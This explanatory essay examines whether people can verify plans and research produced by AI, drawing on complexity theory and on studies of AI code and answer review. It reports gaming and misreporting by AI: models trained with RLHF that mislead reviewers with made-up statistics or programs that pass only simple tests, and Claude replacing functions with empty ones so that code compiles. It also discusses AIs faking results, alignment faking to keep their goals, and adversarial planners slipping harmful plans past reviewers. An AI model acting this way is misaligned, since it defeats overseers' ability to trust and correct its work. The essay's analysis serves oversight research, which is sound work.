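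Their main reason is that the world becomes unpredictable further ahead. Elaborate computer models forecast the weather much better than simple rules do for days to weeks, but after that small errors grow until the models do no better than the seasonal average. They expect the same of companies and countries, because so many people react to each other over so long a time. If an AI chose a company's strategy by searching a huge tree of possible replies, as a chess computer chooses a move, the company would have to obey it blindly, and unforeseen events would soon spoil the calculation. If the AI instead recommended selling a product at a loss to win market share, the board could understand the reason and watch the sales figures.

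Barak and Edelman took their evidence about people from scores on the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, yet the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman inferred that quick information processing matters less for running a large organisation than for medicine. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies choose their leaders for many reasons besides test scores, and because the differences between these men are tiny compared with the gap Yudkowsky expects between people and a superintelligence.

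Barak and Edelman also gave a reason to think that long-range planners would be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and developers reward it when it succeeds. If the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a chance *p* of leading to a dead end, the system reaches the reward with probability (1 − *p*)^*H*. When *p* is 1 per cent and *H* is 1,000, it succeeds about four times in 100,000 attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The obstacle shrinks quickly as the system becomes more skilled. If *p* falls to 0.1 per cent, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. Language models start with a great deal of skill from reading, and since 2022 developers have made reinforcement learning a central part of their training. This includes training on long tasks such as repairing software, where automatic tests can score the result. The obstacle has therefore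 turned out to be much smaller than it looked when Barak and Edelman wrote.

They expected training for short-term results to produce long-term goals only where such goals were connected with doing well in training. Their example is a language model that outputs "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions are bad guesses about what a human writer would put next, but after ten or so the next "blah" is easy to predict. A model that wanted the best total score over a long passage might accept a few bad guesses in order to reach the easy ones. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its developers had trained it to predict each word of human text separately. They also thought that what an AI learned on the job would matter little beside its training. A worker takes in perhaps two million tokens, or word fragments, a year, so a trillion tokens of training text amounts to half a million years of reading.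 (They write five million, which is a slip.)

A planner with no more foresight than its rivals could still get ahead of them by correcting its course as events unfold, as a sailor does without predicting every gust. Money and technology also accumulate, so an early lead may grow, whereas an error in a weather forecast only makes the forecast useless. Barak and Edelman need nearly all strategies of this kind to give little advantage, because Yudkowsky needs only one to work.

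Barak and Edelman's division puts the most worrying plans in the short-term group, which makes it awkward for anyone interested in checking them. A design for microscopic machines is engineering, where they expect AI to be far better than people. They assume that people can judge such products on their merits, and they note that engineers test a bridge's stability before anyone builds it. But engineers know what a bridge has to withstand, and they know much less about what a new kind of machine might do in the open. Even if Barak and Edelman are right about long-range strategy, people still have to check the designs.

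The short-term AIs might also acquire long-term goals. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that this could happen by accident, but they think avoiding it would be easier than aligning an AI built to care about the distant future. A comment under the Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* describes one way it could happen. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training, so that its developers would not change the goal. Its results would look the same as those of an AI that cared only about the task. Developers could also cause the problem. Suppose they discover that an AI faked a test result three weeks earlier, and they train it not to do so again. It may learn to be honest, or it may learn to hide the next fake for longer than three weeks, which already takes some planning ahead. If people relied on such AIs to restrain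 other AIs, that protection could fail when they needed it.

### Alignment research done by AI

The most discussed candidate for a useful output that people could check is alignment research. An AI would suggest how to make the next generation of AI safer, and people would test the suggestion before adopting it. Nobody would have to approve a plan for changing the world, at least until much better AI advisers were available.

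Christiano expected AI systems to be able to generate ideas, find problems with them and propose improvements well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He admitted that this doesn't make the problem go away, because it is not obvious that AIs will solve alignment if people can't, and AI help with research also brings dangerous systems closer.

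He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expects to learn from small-scale failures. He agrees that people have to get alignment right the first time an AI is powerful enough for a failure to be fatal, but he thinks experiments can teach them something about it before then. Researchers already have toy examples of alignment going wrong, and they have standards, which nobody can yet meet, for understanding the inside of a network. The trouble, he thinks, is that companies can build valuable products without passing such tests, so nothing forces them to wait until they can.

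Yudkowsky objects that people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, and that an AI trained on their judgements will learn their mistakes. He imagines that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, holds an essay contest about what it gets wrong on AI risk. The judges keep giving the prize to somebody who says that the risk is even smaller than Open Philanthropy thought. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays, and he asks how anyone could get from there to an AI with better views than the judges. The AI only has to be good at giving the judges what they reward, so the problem can arise even if it is honest and knows nothing that people don't. This objection is broader than the one about missing facts, because teaching the judges new science would not fix their bad judgement about alignment.

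Defenders of automated research answer that developers could train an AI mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and then, more lightly, on research that people judge. These people would judge how the AI changes its mind when it meets new evidence, so they would not have to know whether its conclusions were true. If it reasoned as the best human researchers do, then after long work it should reach about the same conclusions they would have. This is a sensible way to choose a researcher, since universities also hire people whose future discoveries nobody can judge. But it depends on the AI not merely pretending to reason well, and on good habits from checkable tasks carrying over to work that nobody can check. Yudkowsky would say that these are the very things people need to establish.

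In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks there is a real chance of success and a real chance of failure. People might be unable to evaluate the AI's work, the AI might sabotage it, or there might be too little time to do enough of it. He distinguishes empirical alignment research, which consists of experiments on AI systems, from conceptual research, such as arguments about how a future system would behave. People can judge the experiments much as they judge other science. The arguments are harder to judge because experts disagree and often no experiment can settle the matter. Carlsmith hopes that AIs that aren't trying to deceive anyone could do much of the experimental work, and that the results would make the conceptual work easier to evaluate.

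Experiments can settle some questions about a lie detector for AI systems, but others depend on argument. Researchers can train a model to lie on certain questions, then count how many of the lies the detector catches and how many honest answers it flags by mistake. Two teams can compare their scores, and an AI that proposes a better detector can quickly demonstrate the improvement. The developers of a far more capable system also need to know whether the detector will work on a model that learned to lie for its own reasons and may know that the detector exists. Researchers can't measure that before such a model exists. Somebody has to argue from the cases already tested to this one, and that argument can be bad even if a thousand experiments have succeeded.

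So Yudkowsky's objection applies much more strongly to the final judgement that a system is safe than to most of the research leading up to it. People could reject any experiment they failed to reproduce and still gain a lot from the rest. They would lose that protection if they had to hurry, so the disagreement about time matters here too.

### Plans that people can already read

People could end the danger by not building more powerful AI, and that plan is easy to understand. MIRI now presses for something close to it. *The Problem*, published by MIRI, describes human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not step in and halt development. Yudkowsky has said that humanity should back off and make people more intelligent before trying again, because he trusts neither experiments on weak systems nor clever theories to solve alignment in time. Item 4 of his list leaves room for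 this, since the deadline would disappear if progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. His claim that humans could not check a sufficient plan therefore applies to the plan an AI would have to supply if people failed to stop. A worldwide halt would be hard to enforce, and someone would have to work out how to detect hidden computers, but legislators could read and understand the whole treaty.

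Some developers have proposed milder plans that people can also understand. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down together.

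Governments have done less than Amodei asked. The United States and China agreed that month to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, according to Axios. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Neither agreement requires any developer to slow down. OpenAI did pause training its latest models that month, but the Associated Press reported that it did so after its agents had probed US government websites, and that it plans to resume once it is confident in additional safeguards.

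## Is checking a plan easier than finding one?

People who let an AI write their plan need to be able to check it much more easily than they could have written it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies to item 30 of Yudkowsky's list that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. He thinks Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident.

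When a reader asked for examples, Christiano began with the fields he knew. In theoretical computer science, even a mediocre researcher can recognise an important idea that they could never have had. A machine learning paper seldom contains enough data to settle whether it is right, but other people can repeat the experiments. Somebody who commissions a program can run it, ask the programmers to explain what they did, and make them write tests. Confirming that general relativity fits the observations is far easier for physicists than inventing the theory would have been. Anyone who can experiment on a quantum computer can find out whether it works without knowing how to build one. He thought that philosophy and ideas about alignment are also easier to judge than to produce, especially if they must come with a convincing justification, but he knew that other people's intuitions differ.

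In most of these cases the person checking can try the thing out. Christiano said he had less first-hand experience of judging a chip from its design, which is closer to judging a plan before anybody acts on it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples showing that checking isn't always easier. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and a diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose and years to test. A world-scale plan resembles the diet, because its effects arrive late and through a system that nobody fully understands. Wei adds that preparation, such as an answer key for an exam or a good set of tests for a program, can make checking easier. Such preparation requires somebody to know what to test for.

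### A program that halts

Wentworth thinks that Christiano's intuition comes from a biased sample of problems. Factoring is a typical example. Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that a computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible. Computer scientists put factoring in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Wentworth points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that verification is of course easier than generation among problems chosen because verification is easy.

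His counterexample is a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it halts, so checking whether a given program halts can be harder than writing one that does.

Christiano replied that a much more mundane example would have made the same point. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches, he will need very precise instruments and a philosophical account of "tall" to check it, but he can also just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if somebody sent him a program that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops if it finds one, he couldn't tell whether it would ever stop, so he would send it back and ask for another.

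Another reader made this reply more exact by pointing out that in complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem takes, verifying a solution means checking a proof of it. Whoever writes the program should therefore supply a reason to believe that it halts, and the checker may reject any program whose reason is too hard to follow. A different reader gave an example of how much this extra material matters. Someone given only the product of two huge primes has to factor it to learn whether it has exactly two prime factors, but if the primes are supplied too, a computer can confirm the answer quickly. Kosoy added that checking need never be harder than finding, because a checker can always ignore the proof and run the finder's own method. That is true, but it would not help people who turned to an AI because they could not find the plan themselves.

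Websites already use Christiano's approach. It is hard to verify that a piece of HTML, the code of web pages, is harmless, so most sites don't let visitors submit any. They accept a simple formatting language without the dangerous instructions. This also excludes some harmless pages, but that loss doesn't matter to the site's operation. People checking an AI's plans could accept the same kind of loss only if some plan were both clear and powerful enough, and item 30 is the claim that no such plan exists.

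### Two kinds of question

Wentworth did not think that sending unclear plans back would work against a planner that is trying to fool the checker, because such a planner would look for a harmful plan that seems perfectly clear. In his view, the halting problem is hard because the verifier has to be right about every program that anyone might submit, and a safety check on an adversary's work must likewise be right about everything the adversary might submit. He argued that scientists feel able to review papers only because nobody expects them to catch every error, and that almost no one would review if missing one meant a death sentence. He also argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that somebody else's is secure, because the writer can keep to methods they understand, while the verifier has to deal with whatever code they are given.

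Complexity theory separates these two kinds of question. A yes-or-no question *x* belongs to NP if a "yes" always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In symbols, the answer is yes exactly when

there is some *c* for which *V*(*x*, *c*) accepts,

where *V* is a fast checking program and *c* is the proof, whose length may grow only as a fixed power of the length of *x*. Take the question of whether three colours are enough for a map on which neighbouring countries must differ. The proof is a colouring, and *V* looks at each border.

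A question belongs to **co-NP** if the condition has to hold without exception, so that the answer is yes exactly when

for every *c*, *V*(*x*, *c*) accepts.

"Three colours are not enough for this map" is a claim of this kind. One successful colouring refutes it. To confirm it by brute force, a computer would have to rule out every colouring, and a map of 100 countries has 3^100 of them, or about 5 × 10^47. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some claims of this kind have no short proof.

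Whether a plan can work is like the first question, because one course of events in which it succeeds is enough. Whether it hides no harm is like the second, because the answer has to hold in every situation that might arise. A reader of Wentworth's post gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message able to end the world. Even if the plan contains no such message, people can't easily tell that by reading it.

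The same reader thought it might be harder still to tell whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world, and suggested the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including all of NP and co-NP. Its typical questions alternate between "is there" and "for every", as when we ask whether there is a move for White such that, for every reply, there is another move for White, and so on to the end of the game. A takeover would have this form because its later steps would depend on what people did to stop it. Even one alternation can make checking harder. According to *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, it is harder to check that, from every starting point, at least one course of events works out than to check that every course does.

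These classes describe how hard the worst cases get as problems grow, so they don't show that any particular plan is hard to check. For example, if four countries all border one another, anyone can see that three colours are too few to give each a different one. An honest planner can look for plans whose safety is that easy to see, but an adversarial planner can look for the worst cases. Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger for adversaries than for ordinary delegation.

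### Checking a plan in a model

If people know exactly how the world works, the "for all" disappears. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses a simple model of this kind. STRIPS, an early planning program, described the world as a list of conditions that are true or false. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and conditions that it changes. There is only one course of events, so the checker needs to go through the plan only once. It starts from the known first state, confirms that each action's requirements hold, makes the changes, and checks whether the goal is true at the end. Anyone worried about harm can also list forbidden conditions and look for them after every step.

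Finding a plan in this model is much harder. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, even if each action has at most two requirements and two effects. One reason is that the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of 30 discs takes at least 2^30 − 1 moves, or just over a billion, which is too many for a person to read even though each move is easy to check.

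Bylander's method for deciding whether such a plan exists needs little memory, though it may run for longer than anyone can wait. To test whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another, the computer tries every possible halfway state and repeats the test on each half. About 30 halvings reduce a billion steps to one, so the computer has to remember only about 30 states at a time. If only reasonably short plans count, the problem is NP-complete, according to *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999). Finding a short plan is then as hard as any problem in NP while checking one is easy, as in the situation Christiano describes.

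Chance makes the check itself harder. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sand castle. An attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds half the time behind a moat and a quarter of the time without one. Suppose the builder can make only two attempts in all. If he digs and then builds, he gets a castle with probability

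½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8.

If he ignores the moat and tries to build twice, the probability is

1 − (3/4)² = 7/16,

which is better, though few people would guess it from reading the two plans. An exact check has to add up every course of events, and their number can double with each step. Littman and his colleagues proved that judging whether a fixed series of actions is likely enough to succeed is complete for a class called PP, whose problems ask whether most of a huge number of possibilities come out a certain way. Computer scientists believe that these problems are harder than those in NP, and finding such a plan is harder again.

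In practice people would estimate the answer by simulation. A thousand simulated afternoons on the beach would give the castle's chances to within about three percentage points. Simulation is much worse at ruling out rare disasters, because 3,000 runs without one show only that the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. It is even worse against an adversarial planner, whose plan might do harm only on a particular date that no run includes.

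Sometimes nobody knows the probabilities, and the plan has to work whatever happens. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) uses a standard puzzle about defusing a bomb without knowing which package it is in. The safe plan is to put every package down the toilet, flushing in between. Haslum and Jonsson proved that deciding whether a plan of this kind exists can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They could only guarantee that the shortest such plan, if there is one, has at most 2^(2^*n*) steps, where *n* is the number of conditions. With five conditions, that limit is already more than four billion. When a plan is short, the checker can go through every way it might turn out, but 20 unknown yes-or-no facts about the starting state give about a million cases, and 50 give about 10^15.

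All of this assumes that the model is right. A plan that poisons a river passes if the river is not among the conditions. A formal specification, which states exactly what a plan must and must not do, has the same weakness.

Chess endgame tablebases show what machine checking can do when nothing is missing from the model. A tablebase lists the result, under perfect play, of every position with only a few pieces left. Programs build it backwards, marking every position in which Black is checkmated, then every position from which White can reach one of those, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a White win, and so on. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Grandmasters can't explain what most of these moves are for, and the pieces seem to wander until the win becomes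 obvious near the end.

A short program can still check the table. Suppose the table marks a position as won for White in *k* steps, counting each player's move as one step. If it is White's turn, the program looks for a move to a position marked as won in *k* − 1. If it is Black's turn, the program checks that Black has a legal move and that every legal move leads to a position marked as won in *k* − 1 or fewer. It also checks that Black is checkmated in every position marked zero. If every entry passes, every marked win is real. Printing the 500 moves would prove much less, because a printed game shows only one of Black's possible replies at each turn.

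So people can safely rely on a plan that nobody understands, though the example of the thirteenth-century craftsman and the air conditioner might make one doubt it. They can do this in chess because the rules are complete, everybody agrees on what checkmate is, and nothing that happens on the board can hurt anyone, none of which is true of a plan for the world.

### Flaws that are easy to confirm

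Christiano did not accept that adversaries undermine his case. He answered that if an error in a paper meant a death sentence, nobody would dare to write papers either. He agreed that auditors don't catch all fraud, but thought that people delegating work to an AI need only a meaningful chance of catching it. Elsewhere he argued that a firm that tries its hardest to make hardware people will think is useful will usually end up making useful hardware, because a convincing fake is harder to build. That is plausible for a chip, which customers run, but less so for a plan that nobody has tried, because a false sentence is no harder to write than a true one.

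His main answer concerned the "for all" itself. Checking software for security is hard because the attacker can concentrate on one weak point while the defender has to look everywhere. But once somebody reports a hole, others can usually confirm it quickly. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he says that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program but can much more easily judge whether something a language model points out is a bug. AI systems could therefore do the searching, for example by debating each other, while people judge only what the systems find. Complexity theory gives this some support, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim in co-NP.

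A famous mathematical mistake supports both sides. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. He received great acclaim and published two improved versions, according to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*. Peter Guthrie Tait, a professor at Edinburgh, published two papers on the subject. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, showed that Kempe's proof was wrong.

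Kempe had supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Such a map must contain a country with at most five neighbours. Four colours are enough for the rest of the map, so Kempe left this country blank and only had to recolour the others until none of its neighbours had one of the four colours, which the blank country could then take. To do this, he might start from a red country, take it and every red or yellow country connected to it through others of those two colours, and swap red and yellow in all of them.

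In the hardest case, the blank country's five neighbours are, in order, blue, red, green, red and yellow. Kempe could assume that a chain of green and blue countries joins the green neighbour to the blue one, and that a chain of green and yellow countries joins it to the yellow one, since otherwise a single swap would free a colour. The green and blue chain separates the first red neighbour from the yellow one, so a swap of red and yellow that starts at that red neighbour can't reach the yellow one. The green and yellow chain separates the second red neighbour from the blue one, so a swap of red and blue that starts there can't reach the blue one. Kempe made both swaps, which left no red around the blank country, and coloured it red.

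Either swap would be valid alone. But swapping red and yellow turns some yellow countries red, and one of them may have been part of the green and yellow fence. The red and blue swap can then pass through the gap and turn the blue neighbour red. As Robin Wilson explains, Heawood showed that making two such swaps together is not valid in general.

Anyone who has followed the argument this far can confirm the flaw, as Christiano would predict. Yet it went unnoticed for eleven years in a short proof that mathematicians admired, even though Kempe was not trying to deceive anybody. With small changes, the proof still shows that five colours are enough, and MacTutor's *Image of Alfred Kempe* notes that it is the basis of the computer-aided proof found a century later.

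One of Wentworth's readers doubted that confirming flaws one at a time would be enough. People can keep asking an AI for flaws and fixing each one it points out for a long time without gaining a reason to believe that none remain. Still, it is some evidence that a plan is sound if good searchers find no flaws in it. For example, if a plan is as likely to be flawed as sound, and the searchers would find nine flaws in ten, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9 per cent when they find nothing. But people would need to know how good the searchers are at finding flaws that a planner has hidden on purpose.

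Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce software with a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would seldom recognise such a case if they met one, so the lack of known examples proves little. He offered juries as indirect evidence, arguing that they are notoriously unreliable, so there must be arguments whose flaws jurors can't see even after a lawyer points them out. Another reader thought that juries more often go wrong because nobody has explained the legal standard to them, or because they ignore it.

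Christiano answered that people can look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. They can also look in fields where the truth eventually becomes clear. If Alice says a program has a hole and Bob can't follow her reasoning, she can attack the program and show him. Christiano had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found the tricks fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once explained. This is good evidence about tricks that people write into short programs. It is weaker evidence about a slightly superhuman AI, which is the case Christiano thought mattered. Alice also couldn't demonstrate a flaw this way in a plan that can be carried out only once.

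### Buyers who do not know what to look for

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), this time with an argument that doesn't assume an adversary. He considered things he had bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a desk, a chair and a refrigerator. If he researched one of them in depth, he wrote, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He hadn't noticed them because he didn't know what to pay attention to. For example, he had often sat at a desk until his neck was sore before realising that the screen was at the wrong height. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects the same of alignment research that people delegate to AI, because they don't know what to look for there either.

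Wentworth had made a similar argument about experts in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Somebody may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, but Jeff Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know. He could, however, pay for trials of a few proposed cures, which wouldn't require him to know any medicine. Wentworth's buyers are worst off when they can't run a trial or don't know what to measure in it.

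The refrigerator example also shows a limit of complexity theory. Wentworth said he could not write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best for him by his long-term values, even if the test could include a perfect simulation of him. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that it was, he would not know whether the proof started from the right assumptions about his values. A reader observed that this difficulty is different from needing too much computation. A computer could in principle solve any problem in NP or PSPACE by trying every possibility, but nobody can state the refrigerator problem precisely enough for a computer to start on it.

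Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Wentworth was arguing that verification isn't easy, when Christiano had claimed that it is easier than generation. Shah doesn't much care about hidden faults in his refrigerator unless building a better one would be less work than noticing them. Other readers pointed out that they can tell a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one. Shah's distinction is correct, and it is enough for shoppers, who only need to do better than they would by making everything themselves. But a plan that could kill everyone has to be safe, and being able to check it in half the time it would take to write doesn't help if people can't do either.

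Shah also gave a reason to delegate alignment research that does not depend on easy checking. He imagined people who have AIs twice as smart as themselves and must align the next ones, which will be four times as smart. If they have failed to align the present AIs, more research by humans alone is unlikely to save them, and if they have succeeded, they will surely do better with the AIs' help. He assumed that nobody can slow AI progress, and he granted that the difficulty of checking affects whether people should try.

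Another reader, Mark, accused Wentworth of going from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all the important ones are." Wentworth replied that one hard-to-verify property is enough if people will die without it. He named three candidates: whether an AI is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether it will still mean what people mean by words like "human" and "dead" in new situations. Mark answered that there are many kinds of deception and that people can check for some of them. If they catch their AIs in the simple kinds, he argued, they learn that their training method produces deceivers and can stop using it. He did not think this was very likely to be enough. He also doubted that Wentworth had described Christiano's views correctly, and Christiano did not reply.

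### One reviewer and two planners

Mark's answer and Christiano's "meaningful chance" both depend on how often a check fails, and a numerical example shows how much an adversary changes that. Suppose a reviewer passes 95 per cent of good plans and catches 95 per cent of harmful ones, and that 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful by accident. Out of a million plans, the reviewer approves 949,050 good ones and 50 of the 1,000 harmful ones, so about 1 approved plan in 19,000 is harmful.

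Suppose an adversarial planner makes half its plans harmful and disguises them so well that the reviewer catches only half of those. Out of a million plans, the reviewer approves 250,000 harmful ones and 475,000 good ones, so about 34 per cent of approved plans are harmful. The numbers are invented, but the example makes two separate changes, to how many plans are harmful and to how many of those the reviewer catches.

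| Share of submitted plans that are harmful | Reviewer catches 95% of them | Reviewer catches 50% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 approved plan in 19,000 is harmful | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 3 |

Most of the damage comes from the planner submitting many more harmful plans. Disguising them makes matters about ten times worse when harmful plans are rare and about seven times worse when they are common. A reviewer who has only checked honest planners' plans could therefore be excellent at that job and still be useless against a dishonest planner.

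The general rule uses odds. If a reviewer passes a fraction *g* of good plans and a fraction *m* of harmful ones, then

odds that an approved plan is harmful = odds that a submitted plan is harmful × *m*/*g*.

This also shows when Christiano's policy of sending back anything unclear would help. Strictness lowers *g*, since some good plans are unclear, so it makes approved plans safer only if it lowers *m* by a larger proportion. If a reviewer passed just 10 per cent of good plans but only 1 in 1,000 harmful ones, the share of the adversarial planner's approved plans that are harmful would fall to about 1 per cent. If the planner can make harmful plans look clearer than good ones, the same strictness raises that share.

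The risk also depends on what people do after rejecting a plan. If they recognise the plan as harmful and stop using the planner, it has to succeed with its first harmful plan, and a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of such plans gives it a 5 per cent chance. If they only ask for another plan, the planner can keep trying. After 14 harmful plans, the chance that at least one has got past the same reviewer is just over 50 per cent. For a reviewer who catches only half, the chance is 75 per cent after two plans. These figures assume that the planner learns nothing from its rejections.

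## How well do people check AI work they could not have done themselves?

A planner is more likely to get a plan past a reviewer if it learns from its rejections. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives models similar feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The training can therefore reward wrong answers that people approve, as in Yudkowsky's example of the essay contest.

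### Reviewers with a few minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's work before and after the model is trained with RLHF. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs to solve set problems. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and ten engineering and computing students to judge the programs. The reviewers judged work on 250 questions of each kind without knowing which version of the model had produced it. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

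| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong work that reviewers approved, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted human verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

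Training the models raised the share of their work that reviewers approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that was correct. In one of the three set-ups, after training, reviewers judged the work less accurately than a coin toss would. Reviewers approved 1.5 to 1.6 times as much of the wrong work as before. If they still approved correct answers at the same rate, the odds that an approved answer was wrong rose by the same factor.

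The reviewers' comments show how training made the models' errors harder to catch. Before training, the reading model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which gave the error away. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer, sometimes with made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so reviewers fell back on running tests, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer thought of. Reviewers spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so the missed errors were not due to reduced effort.

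The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF than the reading results are. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. A model trained this way will naturally get incorrect programs past people who check them with simple tests.

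The reviewers also lacked time more than ability. The answer key for the reading task came from people with no time limit, so ordinary readers could find the right answers if they had enough time. The reviewers also worked without AI assistants, which judges have in other experiments.

The models had about seven billion parameters and are now far behind the best ones. In the same experiment, when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being right instead of for seeming right, its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that training on tasks a computer can score, which is now common, reduces the problem. But nobody can score a world-scale plan this way until somebody has carried it out.

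### More code than people can read

Software companies now face a daily shortage of time to check AI work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output with AI. They did so in about ten months, going from 21 to 44 proposed code changes per developer per month. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of the changes as written by AI.

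The company also had more developers, so the total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from 19 to 84 per cent. These figures imply that people commented on nearly 1.7 times as many changes as before, while the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

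Reviewers had too many AI-written changes to check, but they do not seem to have been careless with AI code in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and allowed for their size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get through.

The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. In a controlled experiment, developers also had no more trouble maintaining code that others had written with AI help than code written without it. But the company's counts include only faults that somebody noticed, and fewer people were looking. The counts are also weak evidence about slow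 damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands any more.

Most of these developers could have written the code themselves, given time. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, could have too. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Anthropic's AI, Claude, translate Bun from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once, and after 11 days the finished change added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line a second would take 280 hours, longer than the translation took.

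Sumner therefore read only part of the code. Before the translation began, he went through the guide that told Claude how to render each Zig pattern in Rust, and a table of how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. During the work, he watched the output for problems. He also compared a lot of the old and new code side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences. Two of these reviewers, also copies of Claude, examined each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to find what was wrong with it.

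When he found a fault, he usually corrected the instructions that had produced it instead of the code. He once asked for code that would compile, meaning the computer could turn it into a working program. Claude met the request by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones. Anyone who checked only whether the code compiled would have been satisfied. Wen and colleagues found the same weakness with two easy tests, though here a person noticed it within hours.

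Tests did most of the checking. Bun already had them, and because they were written in a third language, they worked on both the old and new versions. On one version of Linux there were 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner accepted the translation into Bun's main code only after every test had passed on every type of computer Bun supports and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. He still did not consider it ready for an official release.

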